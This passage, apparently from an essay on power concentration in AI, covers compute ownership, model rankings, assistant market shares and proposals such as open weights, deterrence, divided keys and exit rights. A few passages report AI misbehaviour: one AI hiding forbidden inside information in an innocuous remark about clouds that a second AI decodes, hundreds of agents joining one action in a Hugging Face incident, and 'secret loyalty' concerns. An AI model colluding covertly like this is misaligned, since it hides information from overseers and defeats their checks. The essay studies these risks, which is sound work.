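### Chips and data centres

Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts its data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. About 56% came from *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest data centres. Nvidia has also committed to buying $390 billion worth of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. The latest increase came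 mainly from multi-year contracts for memory, which may leave less memory for its competitors. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have their own AI chips, but most of them depend on TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It separately estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The data don't cover every owner, so the true shares are uncertain.

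Planned spending will make it harder for newcomers to catch up. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' October forecasts for capital spending in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts expect the major data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

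The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them to build the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column shows each developer's share of the five's combined total.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
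|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

No developer was far ahead of the rest, and the estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. If these five developers used less than half of it, OpenAI had at most about 14% of the world's total.

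OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, although Google also competes with it. SpaceX rents computers to both Anthropic and Google. A developer that rents its hardware depends on its host, much as Ruth, the emulated woman, would depend on hers. Hardware owners could refuse to serve a developer that was becoming too powerful, unless they stood to gain from its success.

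### Frontier models

The leading AI model changes often. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the lead changed 17 times between then and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, and none after GPT-4 lasted much more than three months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

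The count of seventeen changes of lead may overstate the turnover. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 (uncertainty range 155.8 to 167.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 156.2 (153.1 to 164.1). These ranges overlap so much that it is unclear which model is better, so some changes of lead could be measurement error. The count also tracks models rather than companies, so a company that overtook its own earlier model would add to it. But the small differences between the leaders also mean that no company has been clearly ahead for long.

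Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Models that anyone can download are closer to the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models already give people an alternative to the leading companies, though whether publishing them could prevent one actor from gaining control is a separate question.

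The gap in revenue is much larger than the gap in capability. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A firm can stay just a few months behind the leaders for years if it can pay for the next round of chips, but such low revenue makes those chips harder to buy without help from a parent company or a government.

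### Assistants and how people reach them

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, about one in seven people on Earth. The figure comes from an OpenAI product manager, as cited in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an automated summary of a newsletter report. The manager also said that search-like questions to ChatGPT amount to about 20% of Google's search volume.

ChatGPT's lead over other assistants has nevertheless shrunk. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* gives estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026, while Google Gemini's rose from 18.2% to 27.7%. Claude had 10.3%, and five smaller assistants each had between 1.6% and 3.3%.

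Economists often summarise such shares with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, the sum of the squared percentages. For May 2026, the index is 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² plus the squares of the smaller shares, or about 3,060. In December 2024, ChatGPT and Gemini alone contributed about 4,600. American competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same result. That number rose from at most 2.2 in December 2024 to about 3.3 in May 2026.

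ChatGPT looks stronger when measured by web visits. According to the web-traffic company Similarweb, it received 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites in October 2026, compared with 24.2% for Gemini (down from about 27.8% in May) and 11.5% for Claude. The Taiwanese news report *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) points out that these data exclude mobile apps and so miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones.

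Google builds its assistant, Gemini, into its search engine, browser, email service and phones, so people don't need to seek it out. Android users in the United States open Gemini from the operating system twice as often as from its own app, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the Chatbot*. Microsoft has also put its assistant, Copilot, in front of hundreds of millions of people, but with much less success. Clubic's *Ça y est, Gemini vient de passer le cap du milliard d'utilisateurs* reports that among people who had access to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, only 8% kept using Copilot. Building an assistant into existing products seems to help if people already find it good enough.

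Measuring each layer separately also hides how much one company can hold across all of them. Google designs AI chips, owns more AI computing power than anyone else, trains frontier models, and controls a phone operating system and the leading search engine. Google doesn't have a monopoly in AI, but a competitor that relies on it for hardware or access to users could lose more than Google's market share suggests.

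### Restricted access to the strongest models

Rankings usually cover publicly available models, but companies reserve some of their strongest systems for selected customers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security organisations. PYMNTS reports that in testing it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to all paying subscribers but requires an application for Mythos 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse.

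A company has a clear safety reason to keep a model that finds so many flaws away from criminals, but restricting access also lets it decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, written soon after Anthropic first delayed a Mythos model, argues that cybersecurity could entrench the leading developers, because defenders must pay for AI at least as good as their attackers'. The essay described an industry that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to dominate. Google's return to the top of one index later that year suggests that this was premature, though a defender could be just as dependent on three suppliers.

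OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI. He thinks fear of AI escaping human control could lead to this by persuading people to give up liberty for safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). OpenAI's own restrictions show how hard it is to avoid trading liberty for safety.

### What owners have done with their control

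Some owners have already used their position against a competitor. SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, bought the code editor Cursor. OpenAI then announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Programmers could still use OpenAI's models elsewhere, or another developer's models in Cursor, so the decision threatened the product more than its users. The decision would have been much more serious if OpenAI had been the only supplier.

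Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site from which many people download open-weight models. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor*, Nvidia says it aims to make AI more open and accessible. Nvidia has good reason to keep the site open, since people who run their own models need chips. But the purchase would let one company influence both the hardware and the main library of models that people can run without asking a developer.

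An owner can also change what an assistant tells its users. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. In July the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted praise of Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. In both cases a few lines of text changed what Grok told people worldwide. Users noticed because the results were so crude, but most participants in the autocomplete experiments missed a subtler slant.

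Chinese developers must follow their government's limits on political speech. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center, as a US agency, is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but anyone can repeat such tests on models whose parameters are public.

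### What states can make companies do

Governments can still overrule AI companies. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court.

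The dispute shows that a state can punish a company for refusing its terms, and that the company can still stay in business. Claude's share of AI web traffic rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in the year to October. The government gave the military six months to phase out Anthropic's products, so even a powerful customer needed time to replace them.

Anthropic had less choice a few months later. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government made it withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after release, when officials learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Both cases support the view that a company would find it hard to take power while its government was still able and willing to intervene. They are less reassuring about a head of government who wanted control over AI for himself, because officials who can force a company to withdraw a model might also be able to force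 it to remove a restriction.

### Whether a short lead would stay short

Today's small gaps don't rule out a runaway leader, because an intelligence explosion could magnify them, as Cotra argues.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading company's research speed doubles every two months once its AI starts to do most of the work, and that a competitor follows the same path two months behind. The competitor stays two months behind, but the gap in progress, measured at today's pace, grows rapidly.

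| Months since the speed-up began | Leader's research speed | Lead in calendar time | Lead in progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Today's speed | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 | 8 times | 2 months | About 12 months |
| 12 | 64 times | 2 months | Almost 8 years |

If the competitor can rent the leader's AI and run just as much of it, however, both companies speed up together, and the competitor stays two months of today's progress behind. At 64 times today's speed, it could cover that distance in about a day. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether the leader sells the systems it uses for its own research. The restrictions on cyber models show that companies will hold back a system they consider dangerous.

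Computing power could also limit the leading company. If research depends on large experiments as well as ideas, a company with 28% of the top five's computing power can't easily get far ahead of the others, and it may have to rent more from one of them. That would change if investors or a government gave the leader most of the new chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, so today's shares could soon be out of date.

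The 17 changes of lead provide some evidence against runaway growth. If being ahead had already made a company much faster than its competitors, leads should have grown longer, but none has come close to the length of GPT-4's. However, people still did much of the research during that period, and developers are quickly handing more of it to AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This growth doesn't prove that research is speeding up as fast, but it suggests that the conditions behind the short leads are changing. So the record of past leads is good evidence about the next few months but weak evidence about an intelligence explosion.

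### What market data cannot show

A market can be competitive even under complete political control. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers compete fiercely, so their market might score as less concentrated than the global one. But they all have to obey the same government, so a user who switches between their systems to escape a political restriction may find the same restriction in each.

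Market shares also don't show who makes the decisions inside a company. ChatGPT would have the same 1.2 billion users whether one executive could secretly change its instructions or a dozen people had to agree. The figures also don't show whether a model has a secret loyalty, how much ministries and armies depend on it, or what a company's unreleased systems can do. One contract to run an army's command system could matter more for political control than a hundred million people using a chatbot to find recipes.

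Counting AI agents can also greatly overstate how many actors hold power, because one company can run many agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, and that about 700 of them joined the same action. The other 500 or so show that agents from one developer don't all behave identically, though some may never have had the chance to join.

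## Distributing control among several actors

Control is distributed only when several parties can each refuse and nobody can overrule or replace them. Proposals for arranging this among companies, branches of government, states and AI systems differ in how much they rely on somebody to enforce them.

### Competing developers and published models

When several developers sell AI systems, customers can leave a bad one, and each developer employs people with the skill and motive to expose a competitor's misconduct. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that competition makes developers sell better systems sooner and more cheaply, so the rest of the world gains capability along with them.

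Competition may not stop one developer from pulling far ahead. Forethought therefore suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader might also have to sell competitors the trained parameters of models that used a tenth of the *effective compute* of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Effective compute was therefore growing about 13.5-fold a year, so a tenfold gap would equal between ten and eleven months of progress. The rule would work only if a government could find out what the leader had trained and force it to sell.

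Open-weight release needs less enforcement, because a developer can't take back a model that others have downloaded. An opposition newspaper could keep running the model even if every AI company refused to serve the newspaper. But publishing a model doesn't give anyone the chips to run it. A company with a million chips could run 100,000 times as many copies as a newspaper with ten. The developer can also stop publishing new models, leaving everyone else with one that slowly goes out of date. And people who all rely on the same published model share its flaws.

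### Sharing access among institutions and countries

A court can keep all its formal powers and still lose the ability to use them. If a government's AI drafts 500 complicated orders a month and a court with human clerks can examine only 50, the other 450 take effect unexamined. With AI as good as the government's, the court could search all 500 for illegal ones, and an opposition party could check the government's figures. This is the reason for giving the best AI to legislatures, courts and opposition parties as well as to the executive. Their systems would have to come from a supplier that the executive couldn't order to slow or bias them. In 2025 the US House of Representatives began giving its staff Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, which falls far short of guaranteed access to the strongest models.

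*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends something similar between countries: spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democracies. Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively concludes that this is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which comes from a line of research that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

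A common model for such a project is Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with about 61% of the vote, but on important questions it needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5%. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

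Intelsat's history suggests that a leading country will sometimes accept limits in return for partners' money and cooperation. However, satellites that carry telephone calls don't help the largest shareholder overpower the others. If an international AGI ran in American data centres, the American government could seize the machines regardless of the voting rules.

### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of shared ownership. It describes *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which states spy on one another's largest AI projects and sabotage any that seems likely to give its owner dominance. They would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. If every government expects this response, none should seek dominance. The strategy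 would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, so it conflicts with open-weight release.

States have used sabotage to delay rivals. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. This slowed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. An AI project might be harder to find than a centrifuge hall, and its owner could move a finished model to another country in a few hours.

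The timing is also more dangerous than in nuclear deterrence. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack, but here a government must strike before its rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence. Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* calls the result *first-strike instability*. A state that expects a rival to gain permanent supremacy has a reason to attack at once, even if AGI is impossible, as long as everyone believes it is near. The threats would also not protect people from their own rulers, even if they worked against rival states.

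### Cooperation by consent

*Gaming the future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022), which includes a chapter on AI, describes how people and machines could hold each other in check without a ruler. It proposes that they deal with one another by consent, as buyers and sellers do, on computers that make theft and coercion difficult.

Most computers now give a program all the permissions of the person who starts it, so a program that sorts a list could also delete that person's files. In the design the book favours, a program can use only what somebody gives it access to. The woman with the memory aid could let her financial adviser read her pension statement but not her diary, and propose a transfer but not make one. A program from a different developer could then check each proposal.

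The operating-system core seL4 works this way, and a mathematical proof shows that it keeps programs separate. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, it has protected autonomous systems in a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The proof covers the software and assumes that the chip does what its designers say, so a manufacturer that built a back door into the chip could bypass all the permissions.

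The book also calls for organisations to cooperate without handing over their data. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted information that it cannot read. A hospital could help train another party's AI model without seeing the model or giving away patient records. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that the method isn't yet practical for large-scale AI.

Foresight Institute compares the whole arrangement to the US Constitution, which gives officials limited powers, sets institutions against each other and accepts the resulting delays. It expects AI systems to restrain other AI systems in the same way. But the systems might collude. The chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft that it was forbidden to reveal. It hid the information in a remark about clouds on the horizon, which meant nothing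 to human readers. A second AI decoded the remark and changed its investment advice. Strict permissions would not have prevented this, because the first AI was allowed to discuss the weather.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that the kind of technology matters as well as who owns it. Where attacking is easier than defending, he reasons, people need a strong protector, who may become their ruler. He would therefore speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software. He calls this *d/acc*, and the cryptocurrency news site Unchained explains that the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised or differential. In an updated version of the book *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) says that the book and d/acc share many themes.

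The startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours. The idea is hard to carry out because many tools help attackers as well as defenders. An AI that finds flaws in a browser helps whoever uses it first, and a defender who finds a flaw must still persuade millions of people to install the repair.

Buterin also worries about the defenders becoming too strong. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports that he sees the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as separate centres of power, each useful but dangerous if it grows too strong. *Adversarial interoperability* means connecting a product to a dominant company's service without its permission, much as the maker of the Carterfone did with AT&T's network.

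He has suggested cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Advanced chips would stop working unless several international bodies regularly signed a permission. One permission would cover every chip, so the signatories couldn't keep their allies' machines running while shutting down the rest. Bitcoinist reports that he concedes global agreement would be hard to reach.

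### A command that needs five keys out of nine

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret among several people, which can be used to divide a permission. Suppose a secret number *s* unlocks a command that lets an army's AI systems fire on people inside the country. A trusted dealer picks random numbers *a*₁ to *a*₄, draws the curve *f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴, and gives each of nine officials a different point on it. Any five points determine the curve, and its height at *x* = 0 is *s*. Any four points are consistent with every possible value of *s*, so four officials who pool their points learn nothing about it.

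If each of the nine officials has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an illegal order, the chance that at least five agree is about 0.09%. The table shows how this chance changes if one party already controls some of the officials. All the figures are illustrative.

| Key-holders one party controls | Further keys it needs | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5% |
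| 2 | 3 of 7 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 41% |
| 5 | None | 100% |

The protection is mostly gone before the party controls a majority, as happened with Ronin, a network that moved cryptocurrency in and out of a video game. Ronin required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal, and its developer, Sky Mavis, held four. The holder of a fifth key had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody had cancelled the permission. In March 2022 hackers broke into Sky Mavis, used all five keys and took about $600 million.

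A party can also succeed without controlling any official if it supplies the software that all nine use. The program could copy their secrets, or display a harmless order while they approve a different one. If the supplier has a 1% chance of doing this, the total risk rises from 0.09% to about 1.1%. Requiring seven keys, or all nine, would not bring it below 1%. In February 2025, hackers altered the software that staff at the Bybit exchange used to approve transfers. Several people signed what looked like a routine transaction, and the hackers stole about $1.5 billion.

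The officials could use three independent suppliers, with three officials for each, so that no supplier served five key holders. But the scheme would still depend on the people who appoint the officials and those who maintain the machines that obey the command. Splitting the keys would not protect anyone if the president could quickly dismiss five officials, or if an engineer could make the weapons ignore the lock.

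### The case for a single authority

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems independent powers may not be able to. It could end an arms race, because no government would have to fear that another was secretly continuing. It could prevent a rush to colonise space that would waste most of the resources there, and stop competition from selecting for ways of life that nobody wants. He also thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and then to international bodies, and he expects the trend to continue, though he notes that cryptography could make centralised control harder.

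Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the danger of independent powers more concrete. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them with metal, glass and an electric current, cities might not have survived. According to the hypothesis, continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. He recognises that the surveillance needed for this could also support a tyranny.

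The hypothesis is a much stronger argument against giving several actors their own copies of a dangerous capability than against requiring them to control it jointly. Suppose the nine officials each had a separate copy of a weapon, with the same 10% chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one did so would be 61%, compared with 0.09% when five must agree. Publishing a model that can design a plague is like giving out copies of the weapon. Joint control, like the divided key, avoids this, but it works only if nobody outside the group can build the same thing, and preventing that takes a lot of enforcement.

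Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* replies that a world government would also consist of people who might misuse such weapons. The greater its power, the harder ambitious people would compete for its posts, and criminals could blackmail honest officials. If it destroyed itself, it might destroy civilisation too, a point the chapter credits to Robin Hanson. States that opposed it might also go to war before it was fully established. Like Caplan, Bostrom himself grants that a bad world government would have no better-run neighbours to correct it.

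The book's alternative is a *multipolar active shield*, in which sensors and defensive machines with different owners watch for dangerous technology and for one another. If one part went rogue, the rest would have to be strong enough to stop it. Foresight Institute acknowledges that this needs extensive surveillance. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test from far away, but dangerous biology could happen in a small laboratory that looks like any other. So the book accepts much of Bostrom's diagnosis but disputes who should do the policing. That seems the right point to dispute, because Bostrom's urn argument shows why somebody must be able to stop a catastrophe but doesn't show that a single actor must hold that power.

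### Whether rivals cut safety

Competition can push developers into risks that none of them wants. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two equal developers race for a prize worth 100 points. If both test carefully, each has an even chance of winning and gets 50 points on average. A developer that skips tests beats a careful one, but creates a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and takes 100 points from each of them. If only one skips tests, it gets 80 points on average and the careful one loses 10. If both skip tests, the chance of disaster stays at 10% and each gets 35 on average. Each developer therefore does better by skipping tests whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had been careful.

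A fine of 50 points for skipping tests would make testing the better choice. Compared with testing, hurrying would then bring in 30 points instead of 50 against a careful competitor, and a loss of 15 instead of 10 against a hasty one. So a government can reduce racing between companies under its authority without merging them, but nobody can impose such a fine on the United States and China.

Forethought makes a similar distinction when it compares one Western AGI project with several. Merging the projects would reduce racing among Western companies, though regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. The effect on the race with China is unclear. A merged project could pool its chips and build a longer lead, giving it time to pause later. But it might also be slow and bureaucratic, and might lead China to merge its own projects and try harder to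 steal the results.

It is unclear whether a single project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would attract more serious attacks. A very large project might also employ more people who could leak its secrets than several smaller ones would.

Centralising would more clearly concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to detect a secret loyalty, and it would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the US government. Rules could require it to sell access and submit to oversight, but it could break them without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be harmful for this reason, but says nobody should be confident either way.

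That conclusion depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose that merging the projects cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, merging removes 2 points and adds 5, so it does more harm than good. If it starts at 50%, the figure Christiano gives for reckless development, merging removes 10 points, which outweighs the 5 it adds. The two sides could therefore agree about the risk of dictatorship and still disagree about the merger. Forethought also doubts that merging would reduce the takeover risk much.

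The paper argues that the design matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then pass its models to several companies to adapt and sell. Or several projects could continue, with a central body approving each large step in capability. Both options give someone a veto over the most powerful systems, so whoever appoints the people holding that veto also needs oversight.

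### Whether power would stay distributed

Most of these checks exist in some weaker form, but the versions that would matter against a dominant actor are still designs.

| Proposal | What people have tried | What is only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Today's market | Rules that make a leader share its models |
| Open-weight release | Many models that anyone can download | Guaranteed release of models near the frontier |
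| AI for courts, legislatures and opposition | Office assistants for some staff | Equal access to the strongest systems |
| International project | Intelsat, for satellites | A joint AGI project |
| Deterrence | Nuclear threats and sabotage of nuclear programmes | An agreed threshold for sabotaging AI projects |
| Cooperation by consent | seL4 and other secure software | An economy of AI agents built on it, and active shields |
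| Defensive technology | A startup programme | A worldwide cut in computing power |
| Divided keys | Cryptocurrency accounts | Keys to an army's AI systems |

The record of decentralised technology is mixed. Bitcoin pays anyone who contributes computing power, and Foresight Institute credits this with creating the most powerful computing system in the world. Yet *The resolution of the Bitcoin experiment* (2016) observes that supposedly decentralised technologies keep ending up under the control of a few people. In June 2014 one group of miners, GHash.io, briefly supplied more than half of the network's computing power, enough to interfere with other people's payments. After complaints, it promised to stay below 40%. Some miners left, which they could do because they owned their machines and had other groups to join.

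In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects power among advanced AI systems to stay divided. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that hardware takes time to build and that the leaders are close together. Forethought gives an economic reason to expect more than one project. If AGI earns $250 billion in total and costs each project $100 billion to develop, two projects can split the income and both make a profit, but three can't. High development costs may therefore limit the field to a few projects without reducing it to one. Two projects would still offer little protection, because they could merge or collude.

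Rose Hadshar is less optimistic. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes several AI-powered organisations competing until the strongest have absorbed or outmanoeuvred the rest. Human organisations become hard to manage beyond a certain size, and good workers are hard to find. A company that can buy more copies of an AI faces neither limit, so it can turn money into power much faster. Power could also concentrate inside each organisation as loyal AI systems replace its employees, so even if five companies remained, one person might be in charge of each.

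Foresight Institute's framework also depends on the relative size of the participants. A small participant gains by following the rules, because it needs everyone else's cooperation. Once one participant is nearly as large as the rest of the world together, it may do better by taking what it wants. Any rule that limits a participant's size must therefore take effect while the others can still enforce it.

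## The right to leave and rights over one's own mind

Several independent hosts protect a mind only if it can move between them. An *exit right* is a mind's enforceable ability to leave a host, provider or country and continue elsewhere. If minds can leave, a host that treats them badly will lose them, even if nobody can persuade it to behave better. How well this works depends on how difficult or expensive leaving is and on who enforces the right.

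### Exit, voice and Nozick's framework

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, vote or protest, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice. If the parents who care most about teaching move their children out of a bad school, the school loses the people most likely to make it improve.

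The philosopher Robert Nozick based a political ideal on the right to leave. In the "framework for utopia" in his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), people form whatever communities they like, while a minimal state keeps the peace and protects everyone's freedom to join and leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick thought nobody knew enough to design one best society for everybody. Communities would therefore compete for members, and people would find out what suited them by trying it. Socialists could found communes but couldn't force anyone to join. Nozick noted that in Israel, where people could choose to live in a kibbutz, about 6% of adults did so in the 1970s.

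Unlike the communities in this framework, the state that protects the right to leave them has no competitors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that only political or constitutional limits could keep the state in check, and that Nozick mentions none. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas also doubts that a minimal state could guard the framework well. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes his argument that the state's taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus. A right to leave needs an enforcer, and people may find it much harder to leave that enforcer than to leave their community.

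### How much worse a host can make its terms

A host can worsen its terms without giving anyone a reason to leave, as long as staying is still better than going through the move. Tuck School of Business' *Lock-in* gives the example of a customer who would have to spend $100 to change telephone companies and so will put up with extra charges of $99 in total.

The same calculation applies to the woman with the memory aid. Suppose she pays $20 a month, competitors charge the same, and switching would cost her $600 in time and lost records. If she expects to use the service for another five years, the company can raise its price to almost $30 a month before leaving would save her money (60 months × $10 = $600, ignoring interest). It could instead weaken her privacy or show her more advertising, up to the point where she would give $600 to avoid it. Each year of stored memories probably makes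 switching more expensive, so this limit rises over time. The limit also applies only to changes she notices, because a slant she can't detect gives her no reason to leave.

Companies competing for new customers may return some of this money in advance. In a simple economic model, companies that expect to overcharge a customer by $600 later will offer her up to $600 in discounts at the start, so she pays no more overall. A copy of Ruth, the emulated woman, would get no such discount if the company started the copy on its own machines, because no company would have had to compete for her.

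### Portable telephone numbers and portable data

Until May 1993, an American business that changed the supplier of its toll-free 800 number had to change the number too, even if it had printed the old one on every catalogue and business card. Regulators then made the numbers portable. In theory, this could raise or lower prices, because companies can't overcharge existing customers as much when switching is easy, but they also have less reason to attract new customers with low prices.

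Viard found in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* that number portability lowered toll-free prices by about 14% for the average customer. Prices for ordinary long-distance services, which had always been portable, showed no significant effect. AT&T cut prices most on its largest contracts, whose customers had probably found it hardest to leave. It made part of the cut after regulators announced portability but before it took effect, so the prospect of exit was enough to improve the terms. Mobile prices also fell after portability, by an average of $0.50 a month for the smallest plans and $8 for the largest, according to *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*.

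European law gives people a similar right over their data, but the results so far have been much weaker. Since 2018, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people take their personal data from one service to another. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries*, Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024) requested data from 129 online services in each of three years. Only 16% supplied a legally compliant export every time. Moving the data into another service was even harder. In the researchers' earlier 2020 study, about 77% of services accepted no imported data, and the options had not improved by 2022.

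These figures measure what companies offer, and there is less evidence about how many people use the right. CERRE's *Two years of GDPR* (2020) reported little sign that people were exercising it, and *The Right to Data Portability* (Kuebler-Wachendorff and Luzsa, 2021) found that consumers barely knew about it. Yet research described in bidt's *Data portability pays off* found that customers prefer services that offer portability and will accept higher costs to get it.

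The right also leaves out some of what the woman would most need. It covers what she typed into her diary, and noyb's *Your right to data portability (Article 20)* explains that it also covers data her activity generated. It doesn't cover what a company has inferred about her, according to a summary of the official guidelines by Legiscope, a commercial privacy site. Her new assistant would get her diary but not the old assistant's model of which reminders upset her. Leaving that model behind might protect her from someone who bought it, but the new assistant would have to learn about her again.

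### East Germany before and after the Wall

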